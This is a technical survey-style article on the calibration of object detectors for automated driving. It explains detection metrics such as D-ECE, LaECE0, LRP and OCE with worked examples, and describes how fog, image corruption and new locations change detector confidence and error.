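# Calibration and uncertainty estimation of object detectors under dataset shift

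## What an object detector reports and what calibration means

An object detector takes an image or a lidar scan (a cloud of distance measurements from laser pulses) and returns a set of boxes. Each box has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some detectors also estimate the uncertainty of the box's position. Automated vehicles depend on object detectors to find other road users, and their software acts on the scores. For example, a braking function may respond to a box scored 0.9 and ignore one scored 0.1.

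Calibration is the agreement between a detector's confidence scores and how often its boxes are correct. Engineers normally check it on images that resemble the training images. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the detector processes in use. Fog, a new country and a replacement camera all cause it. A detector that was well calibrated in development may then become poorly calibrated on the road, with no outward sign.

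### From camera frame to output list

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of object detection across changing conditions, represents a detector's output for an image x as a set of triples, f(x) = {(bᵢ, cᵢ, sᵢ)}, where bᵢ is a box, cᵢ a class and sᵢ a score. The detector computes this set from the pixels in several steps.

Some object detectors extract visual features from an image and then make a prediction at every point of a dense grid. *TrackFlood* (2026), a paper on attacks that slow down perception software, gives the grid size for two recent members of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. For a front-camera frame resized to 640 by 640 pixels, their grid has 8,400 positions. Each position yields the coordinates of one box and a score for every class the detector can recognize. With the 80 classes of COCO, a standard benchmark of everyday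 photographs, that makes 672,000 scores per frame. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fills a fixed list of 300 prediction slots instead of using a grid.

Most of the 8,400 candidates fall on road or sky and get scores near zero. The rest cluster, because neighbouring positions on the same car produce nearly the same box. The duplicates are usually removed by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next remaining box. *GTR* (2026), a paper on efficient network design, used settings typical of benchmark practice in its speed tests of several YOLO models: a minimum score of 0.001, an overlap limit of 0.7 and at most 300 boxes per image. Suppression takes longer in crowded scenes, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *YOLOv10*, trained a network to produce one box per object so that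 they could drop this step. YOLO26, a later model in the family, also produces one box per object without suppression.

Last comes the operating threshold, the score below which a deployed detector discards its detections. What survives is the output list.

### Right boxes, wrong boxes and missed objects

To grade that list, researchers need images on which people have drawn the true boxes, and a rule for when a predicted box matches a true one. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1 and disjoint boxes an IoU of 0. Sliding a box sideways by only a third of its width lowers its IoU with its old position to 0.5.

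The evaluation procedure matches detections to real objects in order of score, highest first. A detection that overlaps a real object of its class by at least the chosen IoU, commonly 0.5, is a true positive. A detection that matches nothing is a false positive, and so is a second box on an object already matched to a higher-scoring box. A real object left without a match is a missed object. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the same definitions and notes that true negatives are rarely counted. This makes sense because an image has no natural number of empty locations.

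Two ratios follow. Precision is the share of detections that are true positives, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a frame shows four cars and the detector returns five car boxes:

| Score | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | true positive | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | false positive | 0.67 | 0.50 |
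| 0.5 | true positive | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | false positive | 0.60 | 0.75 |

At a threshold of 0.7, the detector has perfect precision but misses two cars. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 finds a third car but adds one false positive. Average precision (AP) summarizes performance across all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve, here about 0.69. In practice, AP is calculated over a whole test set, one class at a time. The COCO version then averages over all classes and over ten IoU limits from 0.5 to 0.95, as *Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) explains.

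Nearly all work on detection uses AP as its main metric, but detectors with the same AP can behave very differently. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) constructs three detectors with an AP of 0.5. One finds only half the objects and makes no false positives, while another finds every object but draws a near-duplicate beside each correct box. AP also doesn't show where to set the score threshold. When the same group searched for the best threshold, it varied considerably between classes and between detectors. A detector's AP in deployment can therefore differ from its benchmark AP. In tests that accompany *DETRPose* (2025), raising the minimum score from 0.001 to 0.25 cut a YOLOv8 model's AP from 50.0 to 45.5 on COCO's hundred-point scale, because the higher threshold discards correct boxes with very low scores, which count towards AP.

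The choice of threshold strongly affects a detector's errors, as the preliminary study *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows. The study set the threshold of YOLOv8x, a large detector trained on COCO, to miss at most 20% of objects in clear-day images from the driving dataset BDD100K. At night, the same threshold missed 28 to 36%. New thresholds fitted to the night images brought misses back within the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false positives per image. Near the upper end of that range, the detections would be of little use to a vehicle's planner.

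### What calibration means

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate calibration with 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. Formally, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. Similarly, about 80 of 100 boxes that a calibrated detector scores at 0.8 should be true positives. Whether a detector is calibrated depends on the IoU threshold, since a stricter threshold turns some true positives into false positives without changing the scores.

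A finite test set usually has too few predictions at exactly 0.8 confidence to check whether 80% of them are correct, so researchers group predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. If the model is calibrated, the bars reach the diagonal. Bars below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, meaning the model is right less often than its scores imply, and bars above it indicate underconfidence.

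The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose 1,000 predictions fall into two confidence bins. One holds 700 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are right, and the other holds 300 with an average confidence of 0.60, of which half are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10, or 6.5%. Because each bin is weighted by its share of the predictions, a badly calibrated bin with few predictions has little effect on the ECE. The result also depends on the choice of bins, and Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) caution in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that common estimators of the ECE can be strongly biased. Detectors need their own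 calibration measures, partly because they output many boxes with scores near zero, which dominate the average.

### Overconfident networks, and some that are not

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the small neural networks of the time gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that modern networks were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network from the 1990s had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it from overconfidence.

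"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" proposed several causes of poor calibration but did not claim to have proved any of them. In its experiments, calibration worsened with deeper or wider networks, with batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises training, and with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The paper's proposed explanation is that the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, rewards high confidence in the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence, and some of that confidence is misplaced on new images. In one training run, the loss on test images grew worse while the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so the network became more accurate while its probabilities became less reliable. The paper also popularised temperature scaling, which corrects a network's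 confidence by dividing its raw outputs by a single fitted number.

Later work has not confirmed the common claim that modern networks are generally overconfident. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that some of the newest, including the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were both accurate and well calibrated. Extra training data did not explain this, since enlarging the pretraining set of one convolutional family from 1.3 million to 300 million images hardly changed its calibration error after temperature scaling. They suspected that the architecture was responsible.

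Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested a newer generation of models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and found them underconfident on ImageNet, the standard photograph benchmark. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of images correctly with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly with an ECE of 0.038. The Vision Transformer result agrees with Minderer's group, but ConvNeXt's higher error contradicts the hope that calibration would keep improving with accuracy. Corrupting the images reduced the newer models' calibration error, because corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy and so partly offsets their initial underconfidence. On four biomedical datasets the ranking changed again, and convolutional networks of either generation were the best calibrated.

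All three studies tested classifiers, so their figures do not carry over to detectors. For detectors too, however, one cannot infer the direction of the error from a model's age or accuracy, and must measure it for the model and data in question.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

ConvNeXt is more accurate than the Vision Transformer but less well calibrated, so accuracy and calibration are separate properties. The ability to rank good predictions above bad ones is a third property, separate from both.

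If 30% of a detector's boxes are correct and it gives every box a score of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. It is also useless, because no threshold can separate the correct boxes from the incorrect ones. Any detector that always reports its base rate, the overall fraction of its boxes that are correct, is calibrated in this way. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the general point that a model can be calibrated and still be far from the true classifier.

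Conversely, dividing every score in the table of five car boxes by ten leaves the order of the boxes, and therefore the AP, unchanged, but the best box in the frame now has a score of 0.09. A leaderboard built on AP therefore gives no information about calibration. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) points out that anyone who applies one threshold, say 0.5, to all classes needs 0.5 to mean the same thing for a bus as for a bicycle, and that AP computed class by class does not reward this.

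Ranking is enough to pick the best box, but a vehicle must also weigh false positives against missed objects, and for that it needs probabilities. Taylor and colleagues make this trade-off explicit. Let λ be the number of false positives one would accept to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability p adds 1 − p false positives on average, while dropping it causes an expected loss equivalent to λp false positives. Keeping the box is therefore at least as good as dropping it whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ), so with λ = 9 the system should keep every box whose probability is 0.1 or more. If the scores are twice as high as they should be, a box scored 0.1 is real only one time in twenty, and the system accepts up to nineteen false positives per avoided miss instead of the intended nine.

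Calibration in detection, unlike in classification, does not account for missed objects. A classifier gives an answer for every image, whereas a detector can return nothing. A detector that finds only one car in four still satisfies the definition of calibration if its confidence scores match how often its boxes are correct. Taylor and colleagues write that a miss "leaves no trace at run time".

### Kinds of dataset shift

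Different forms of dataset shift damage a detector's scores in different ways. The simplest is covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between images and objects stays the same, as when a detector trained in clear weather is used in fog. In principle, a network that had learned this relation exactly would stay calibrated. A real network learns an approximation, fitted to the kinds of images that were plentiful in training, so it may lose calibration on foggy ones.

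Class frequencies can change too, as when one city has more pedestrians than another. Suppose that in the first city, four of every five pedestrian boxes scored 0.8 are correct and the fifth is a look-alike, such as a figure on a poster. In a second city with half as many pedestrians and the same number of look-alikes, only two of every three such boxes are correct, or 67%. The scores are now overconfident, even though pedestrians look the same in both cities.

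The third form is the unknown object, one whose class does not occur in the training data. A detector trained without electric scooters may draw no box around one, or may label it a bicycle with a high score. Every class the detector can assign to such a box is wrong, so the only calibrated score would be 0.

These shifts occur together on real journeys. Nightfall, for example, darkens the images and reduces the number of pedestrians. Deshmukh and colleagues add changes of context, such as a car appearing in a car park instead of a street, and differences in how annotators draw boxes, which alter the IoU and therefore the number of true positives. They also show why detection suffers more than classification. If the early part of the network proposes no box near a pedestrian in the fog, no improvement to the later stages can recover that pedestrian, and neither can any correction of the scores.

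Researchers divide a model's uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as when a distant pedestrian covers only a dozen pixels. More training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, such as when a network trained only on sunny scenes is run on snowy ones, and could be removed with more training data of the right kind.

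## Measuring whether detection scores match outcomes

The expected calibration error (ECE) compares a classifier's confidence with its accuracy. A detector has no accuracy in this sense, because the number of boxes it returns varies from frame to frame and nobody can count its true negatives. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (Küppers, Kronenberger et al., 2020) therefore replaces accuracy with precision.

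They also considered recall but ruled it out, because calibrating against it would require a score for every missed object, and missed objects have none. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) takes the same approach, estimating the probability that each returned box is wrong and counting missed objects separately because they have no box to assign a probability to.

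Precision depends on the IoU cut-off, so a detector's calibration error means little unless the cut-off is given. When Küppers and colleagues tested detectors on COCO, raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.75 increased the calibration error of Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, from 19.2% to 32.5%. The error of SSD, which does both in a single pass, rose from 6.6% to 19.7%.

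Precision depends on the labels too. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined the annotations of four standard datasets, including COCO and the urban driving set Cityscapes, and found that annotators had left out objects. When a detector finds an unlabelled object, the evaluation counts the box as a false positive, so measured precision is too low and the detector looks more overconfident than it is.

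### Confidence against precision

The detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) has the same form as the ECE:

D-ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |precisionₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the number of boxes, nₘ the number in bin m, and confidenceₘ their average score.

The original D-ECE can also group boxes by position and size. Küppers and colleagues call a detector perfectly calibrated only if P(correct | score = p, class = y, box = r) = p for every score, class and box, where r gives the box's centre, width and height relative to the image. They had noticed that one detector's calibration error on COCO grew towards the edges of the image. Errors there matter for driving because pedestrians stepping off the kerb often first appear at the edge of the camera's view.

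An average over the whole image can hide miscalibration that varies with position. Küppers and colleagues constructed an artificial detector whose scores and precision both fall towards the image edges, but at different rates. Its calibration error was 7.3% when boxes were binned by score alone. Applying a single correction to all boxes reduced this to 1.1%, but the error was still 8.7% when boxes were binned by both score and position.

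Binning detections by more variables requires more data. Five bins each for score, horizontal position, vertical position, width and height give 3,125 combinations, many of which hold few boxes or none. Küppers and colleagues left out bins with fewer than eight boxes, and they warn against comparing D-ECE values computed with different numbers of dimensions. D-ECE now usually means the version binned by score alone.

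As an example, suppose a car detector returns ten boxes, each on or near a different car:

| Score | IoU of the five boxes | Precision at IoU 0.5 | Mean IoU of correct boxes | Mean IoU of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The gap between score and precision is 0.1 in both bins, so D-ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. The detector is overconfident at a score of 0.9 and underconfident at 0.5.

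### Including how well the box fits

D-ECE gives a correct box with an IoU of 0.55 the same credit as one with an IoU of 0.95. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, point out that two detectors with equal precision can differ greatly in how well they place their boxes. In their localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE), the target for the score is precision multiplied by the mean IoU of the correct boxes:

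LaECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |confidenceₘ − precisionₘ × IoUₘ|

They use 25 bins, compute the sum for each class and average over classes, so that common classes do not dominate.

In the example, the target is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for the boxes scored 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 for those scored 0.5. The gaps between score and target are 0.30 and 0.08, and LaECE is 0.19. The boxes scored 0.5 were underconfident by D-ECE but are overconfident by LaECE, because loose box placement lowers the new target.

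If the example had ten more cars that the detector missed, recall at IoU 0.5 would drop from 70% to 35%. D-ECE would still be 0.10 and LaECE 0.19, because both formulas sum only over the boxes the detector predicts.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, objected to the cut-off that remains inside LaECE. In one of their street images, a detector drew a box with an IoU of 0.48 around a car. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ideal score for that box is 0, the same as for a box on empty road, although the detector had found the car. They therefore set the cut-off to zero and made the IoU itself the target:

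LaECE0 = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |confidenceₘ − IoUₘ|

The mean IoU now covers all boxes in the bin, and a box that matches no object counts as 0. A second measure, the localisation-aware adaptive calibration error (LaACE0), treats every box as its own bin:

LaACE0 = (1 / n) × Σᵢ |scoreᵢ − IoUᵢ|

Kuzucu and colleagues average both measures over classes. In the example, LaECE0 is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.69| + 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.58| = 0.145, and LaACE0 is 0.185. LaACE0 is never lower than LaECE0 because it measures each box's error separately, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel as they do within a LaECE0 bin. The difference can be large, as with Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector that had a LaECE0 of 12.7% and a LaACE0 of 27.1% on COCO.

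A score that matches the IoU gives more detail than one that matches precision, but it is not the probability that an object is there. Under LaECE0, a score of 0.6 may mean that a car is certainly there but its box is loose, or that there is a 60% chance of a car with a perfect box.

LaACE0 can be lower for overconfident scores than for calibrated ones. Suppose a detector cannot distinguish between boxes in a group where 60% have an IoU of 0.9 and 40% lie on empty road, with an IoU of 0. Their mean IoU is 0.54, so scoring them all at 0.54 makes LaECE0 zero. LaACE0 is 0.43 at that score but only 0.36 at a score of 0.9, because average absolute error is lowest at the median, which is 0.9 here, rather than the mean.

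### Which boxes enter the sum

All these measures average over the boxes a detector returns, so adding or removing boxes changes the result. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania showed this by adding dummy boxes, one pixel in size and scored 0, to each image's output. Boxes that match nothing and have a score of 0 are perfectly calibrated, so adding more of them lowered LaECE while AP stayed the same. Ten such boxes would halve the D-ECE in the example to 0.05. Real detectors also return surplus boxes. ATSS, a single-stage detector, returned 86 per image on COCO's validation set, which has about seven objects per image.

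Many papers exclude this padding by computing D-ECE only on boxes that score above 0.3. Kuzucu and colleagues criticise this practice because the same papers compute AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, however low their scores, so D-ECE and AP are measured on different sets of boxes. They also object that a deployed detector has one operating threshold and outputs one set.

Their other objection is that a fixed threshold favours some detectors over others. They compared five detectors on COCO, and RS R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN trained with a ranking loss, had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.3 and the best at 0.7. In another comparison, Cal-DETR, a transformer trained for good calibration, came first only at 0.3. The choice of threshold can distort AP just as badly. When Kuzucu and colleagues removed all boxes scoring below 0.5, RS R-CNN's AP was about 20 points higher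 than ATSS's and about 10 points higher than Deformable DETR's, because it gives higher scores and so lost fewer boxes.

They recommend a separate threshold for each detector, chosen with the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP). Oksuz, a co-author of LaECE and LaECE0 as well, introduced LRP with others in 2018 as an alternative to AP. With the IoU cut-off at zero, as Kuzucu and colleagues set it, the formula is

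LRP = (N_FP + N_FN + Σ (1 − IoU)) / (N_FP + N_FN + N_TP)

where N_FP, N_FN and N_TP count false positives, missed objects and true positives, and the sum runs over the true positives. LRP is 0 for a detector that finds every object with a perfect box and returns nothing else, and 1 for a detector with no matches.

A low threshold keeps false positives and a high one discards true positives, so LRP is lowest somewhere in between. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania found that LRP was lowest at a threshold of about 0.3 for ATSS and 0.7 for Faster R-CNN, and that both detectors then kept about six boxes per image. Choosing each detector's threshold this way narrowed the gaps in accuracy between detectors. RS R-CNN was 0.8 LRP points better than ATSS and 1.4 points worse than Deformable DETR.

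LRP also accounts for missed objects, which the calibration measures do not. In the example, all ten boxes overlap a car and so count as matches, and LRP is 0.365. Adding the ten extra cars raises LRP to 0.68 but leaves LaECE0 unchanged. Kuzucu and colleagues report both measures and show how to read them using Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors on COCO at the time. After recalibration, Co-DETR found 77.3% of objects with a precision of 89.9% and an average IoU of 81.2%, and its scores differed from the IoU by 19.3 percentage points on average. An object counts as found even if its box barely overlaps it, because the cut-off is zero.

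However, the threshold comes from labelled validation images and may not suit other conditions, as Taylor and colleagues found when they moved from images taken on clear days to images taken at night.

### One calibrated box per object

Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024, *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*) count errors per object instead of per box. They developed this measure from an analysis of detection transformers (DETRs), which return a fixed number of predictions for every image, usually several hundred.

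During training, an algorithm pairs each real object with exactly one prediction, choosing the pairs with the lowest total matching cost. All other predictions are labeled "background". The loss for a paired prediction is −log p(true class) plus a penalty for a badly placed box. The loss for an unpaired prediction is −w × log p(background), where w is a small weight such as 0.1, because unpaired predictions far outnumber paired ones.

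If an image contains one car and two predictions both give it a high score, training pairs only one of them with the car, and the other incurs a large loss for not predicting background. Park and colleagues prove that the total loss is lowest when one prediction has the true class probabilities and every other prediction assigns background a probability of 1. They call this the specialist strategy.

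In practice, which prediction will be paired is uncertain. If a prediction has probability P of being paired with the object, the loss is lowest when its total probability for the object classes is

P / (P + w(1 − P))

This is close to P when P is near 0 or 1, but in between, the small weight on background raises it well above P. With w = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the formula gives 0.91, so this loss encourages overconfidence where the pairing is uncertain. The analysis covers a single object and extends to several only if they do not compete for the same predictions. Park and colleagues give examples but no proof for crowded scenes with overlapping objects.

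The suppressed predictions still tend to have accurate boxes, because any of them might be paired with the object during training, and a random box would then incur a large loss. In tests on COCO, Park and colleagues found that predictions paired with background had scores close to zero but often overlapped a real object well. A low score for "person" can therefore mean that the detector is rightly unsure, as with a figure on a billboard, or that the score belongs to a suppressed prediction for a pedestrian in plain view. A system that relied on the suppressed prediction's score would badly underestimate the risk.

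Park and colleagues' object-level calibration error (OCE) starts from the real objects. For each one, it takes all returned boxes that overlap the object by at least the IoU cut-off and averages their class probabilities. It then computes a Brier score, the squared difference between these averages and the correct answer, summed over classes:

OCE = (1 / number of objects) × Σ_objects Σ_classes (correct − average probability)²

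Here "correct" is 1 for the object's true class and 0 for every other class. If no box overlaps the object, the probabilities count as zero and the object contributes 1. Park and colleagues combine the results for cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.75.

In the car example, with a cut-off of 0.5, each of the four correct boxes scored 0.9 contributes 0.01 and each of the three scored 0.5 contributes 0.25. The three cars with loose boxes count as missed and contribute 1 each. OCE is therefore 0.38, and the ten extra cars raise it to 0.69.

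This makes OCE useful for choosing an operating threshold. A very low threshold keeps the suppressed duplicates, which pull down the average probability for each object, and a very high one leaves some objects with no box. The best threshold was about 0.3 for most of the DETRs tested, which suggests the conventional value was reasonable for them. For UP-DETR it was about 0.5. D-ECE and LaECE0 were lowest at thresholds near 1, where only a few nearly certain boxes remained, and AP was highest with almost no threshold.

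Park and colleagues correctly criticise LRP for ignoring the scores of the boxes that survive the threshold, which is why Kuzucu and colleagues pair it with a calibration measure. OCE sums over objects, so a false positive on empty road adds nothing to it. If the detector in the example gave all ten boxes a score of 1, OCE would improve from 0.38 to 0.30, while D-ECE would worsen from 0.10 to 0.30. OCE correlated strongly with D-ECE (0.79) and LaECE0 (0.86) on COCO, but Park and colleagues calculated those figures from six models, using only predictions matched to real objects. OCE therefore needs to be paired with a box-level measure wherever false alarms matter, as they do for a braking system.

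### Bins, kernels and the choice of cut-off

Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*, put the box-level measures into one framework. They measure how similar a box is to its object, usually by IoU, and use a link function to convert the similarity into a correctness value z between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated if, for every score s, the boxes scored s have an average z of s. D-ECE measures this calibration with a z that jumps from 0 to 1 at an IoU of 0.5, and LaECE0 measures it with z equal to the IoU. The link function can also take other forms, such as one that keeps z at 0 up to an IoU of 0.5 and then raises it steadily to 1.

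They also replaced the bins. Their estimator compares each box's score with a weighted average of the correctness of all other boxes:

CE = (1 / n) × Σᵢ | Σⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) zⱼ / Σⱼ k(sᵢ, sⱼ) − sᵢ |

The sums over j leave out box i. The kernel k gives more weight to boxes whose scores are closer to box i's. As the number of boxes grows, the estimate converges to the true calibration error. It is also differentiable, so a network can be trained to reduce it.

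For measurement alone, the kernel estimator has a modest advantage over D-ECE. On synthetic data with a known calibration error, the two performed similarly, and both came close to the true value with a few thousand boxes. The kernel estimator compares every pair of boxes, so its computation grows with the square of the number of boxes.

The IoU cut-off affected the error much more than the estimation method did. On Pascal VOC, an older benchmark with 20 classes, the single-stage detectors RetinaNet and FCOS had errors of 8.0% and 15.8% at a cut-off of 0.5. At 0.75, RetinaNet had the higher error, with 17.9% against 15.6% for FCOS. Popordanoska and colleagues also reported the error averaged over the ten cut-offs that the COCO benchmark uses for AP.

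Kuzucu and colleagues reject averaging the error over IoU cut-offs. They give the example of a single box with an IoU of 0.60 and a score of p. At a cut-off of 0.50 the box is correct and the error is 1 − p, and at 0.75 it is wrong and the error is p. The average is (1 − p + p) / 2 = 0.5 for every possible score, so no score is better than any other. With all ten cut-offs, the same happens to a box with an IoU of 0.74, which passes five and fails five.

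The objection is strongest for single boxes but also applies to larger bins. Of the five boxes scored 0.9 in the example, 80% are correct at a cut-off of 0.5 and 40% at 0.75. Any average score between 0.4 and 0.8 would give the same error of 0.2 when averaged over the two cut-offs, so the measure cannot be used to determine which of those scores is right. Reporting the error separately for each cut-off avoids the problem.

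For very small objects, IoU may be the wrong test of correctness at any cut-off. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied the detection of people in infrared images from drones, where a person may be only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. If a detector places a box of that size 2 pixels to one side and 1 pixel too high, the IoU is only 0.30, so the person counts as missed and the box as a false positive. The same displacement of a 32 by 96 pixel box gives an IoU of about 0.87. When they added a training penalty based on IoU, the calibration error rose in all three groups of images they tested.

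Their alternative, the normalised Wasserstein distance, treats each box as a two-dimensional bell curve and measures how far apart the curves are. The displaced small box scores 0.87, and a box of any other size displaced by the same distance would get the same score. Of the detections that failed the IoU test at a threshold of 0.5 and had no other person nearby, 83.8% passed the new test at the same threshold.

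The new test may be too lenient, though. Zhang and Su scale the distance by the dataset's typical box size, 15.6 pixels, so two boxes of equal size pass whenever their centres are less than about 10.8 pixels apart. A box 4 pixels wide could be 10 pixels to one side of a person, without touching them, and still count as correct.

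## What weather, image corruption and new places do to calibration

Most of the calibration errors quoted so far were measured on test images that resemble the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how classifiers behave as the test data becomes less like the training data. They trained networks on two photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur and added noise, at five intensities each. They also tested a text classifier on newsgroup posts about topics missing from its training data, and an ad-click prediction model with a growing share of its inputs replaced by random values.

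A calibrated network would stay calibrated if its confidence fell as fast as its accuracy, but none of the methods in the comparison achieved this. On both photograph datasets, accuracy fell and the ECE rose as the corruption grew stronger. Good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones.

Temperature scaling showed this most clearly. Its ECE was low on clean and lightly corrupted images but climbed steeply as the corruption got worse. On the advertising data, the scaled model gave worse probabilities under shift than the unscaled one. The temperature is a single number fitted on clean data, so it cannot adapt when an image is blurred.

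Deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, performed best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong corruption, so the ensemble's larger size alone doesn't explain the result. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages repeated passes through one network with units randomly switched off, usually did better than temperature scaling. A method that learns a probability distribution over the network's weights did best on handwritten digits, but Ovadia and colleagues struggled to make it work on larger datasets, so rankings from small datasets may not hold on large ones.

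A detector, unlike these classifiers, can respond to a bad image by returning fewer boxes, and that changes what its calibration error measures.

### Test sets for detectors

The simplest way to test a detector under shift is to corrupt its ordinary test images, because the true boxes stay the same. Kuzucu and colleagues applied 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to 2,500 COCO images and 250 Cityscapes images. They used only the three mildest of the five severity levels, since the stronger ones can erase small objects that are still labeled. They averaged their results on the corrupted sets over the 45 combinations of corruption and severity, which can hide a severe failure under one type of corruption.

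Foggy Cityscapes adds more realistic simulated fog to Cityscapes images, with visibility of 600, 300 or 150 metres. Kuzucu and colleagues used the foggy versions of the same 250 images and averaged the results over the three distances. Only the fog differs, so any change in the results comes from it.

Other test sets use entirely different images. Obj45K contains 45,000 photographs from another collection, Objects365, with objects from the same 80 classes as COCO. BDD45K, drawn from the driving dataset BDD100K, is the equivalent test set for detectors trained on nuImages, another driving dataset. Camera, scenery, object frequencies and labelling habits can all change at once, so these tests resemble real deployment more closely, but they cannot show which change made the results worse.

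Research on adapting detectors to new conditions commonly uses two further tests. In the first, researchers train on Sim10k, which contains 10,000 street scenes rendered with the video game Grand Theft Auto V, and usually test on the cars in Cityscapes. In the second, they train on images from one place and test on images from another. Cityscapes includes a mild version of this shift because its training and validation sets cover different cities, so the clear images that Kuzucu and colleagues treat as in-distribution show cities absent from the training set. The move from nuImages, recorded in Boston and Singapore, to BDD100K, recorded in the United States, is a larger change of place.

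### Uncorrected detectors before and after shift

Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR without any correction of its scores. They used an existing version trained on COCO, trained another on Cityscapes themselves, and chose the operating thresholds on clean validation images. All figures are percentages, and lower is better:

| Test images | LaECE0 | LaACE0 | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 12.7 | 27.1 | 57.3 |
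| COCO, corrupted | 14.6 | 28.7 | 71.5 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 35.8 | 72.0 |
| Cityscapes, clear | 20.3 | 26.0 | 57.2 |
| Cityscapes, corrupted | 21.4 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 22.3 | 69.4 |

Corrupting the COCO images raised LRP by 14 points but LaECE0 by only 2. The same group tested six other uncorrected models, three that outline objects with masks instead of boxes and three trained on LVIS, a dataset with about a thousand classes. Corruption raised their LRP by 9 to 14 points and their LaECE0 by only 0.6 to 1.5. LaECE0 varied much more between detectors, ranging from 10.6% to 34.4% across 14 uncorrected detectors on clean COCO images.

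Deformable DETR detected objects about as poorly on Obj45K as on corrupted COCO images, with an LRP of 72.0% against 71.5%, but it was worse calibrated on Obj45K, where its LaACE0 was 7 points higher. One possible reason is that corruption removes visual evidence, which lowers the confidence scores along with the quality of the detections. A photograph from another collection can be sharp, so the scores may stay high even where the scene is unfamiliar or the annotators followed different rules. Kuzucu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

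On Cityscapes, fog raised LRP from 57.2% to 69.4%, yet both calibration errors fell. The detector would seem to work better in fog than in clear weather if judged by calibration error alone.

### How calibration error can fall while detection gets worse

Calibration error averages over the boxes that survive the operating threshold. Suppose a set of clear images shows 100 cars, and the detector returns 100 boxes:

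- 60 boxes on nearby cars, each with a score of 0.8 and an IoU of 0.75
- 40 boxes for distant cars, each with a score of 0.6, of which 30 overlap a car with an IoU of 0.6 and 10 match nothing

The second group's mean IoU is 0.45, so its scores are 0.15 too high, compared with 0.05 for the first group. LaECE0 is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 9%. The detector misses 10 cars, and LRP is 43%.

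Suppose that fog lowers the scores of all the distant boxes below the threshold and leaves the nearby ones unchanged. The 60 remaining boxes are each 0.05 overconfident, so LaECE0 drops to 5%. The detector now misses 40 cars, and LRP rises to 55%. The calibration error fell because the detector stopped finding the distant cars, whose boxes were its least reliable.

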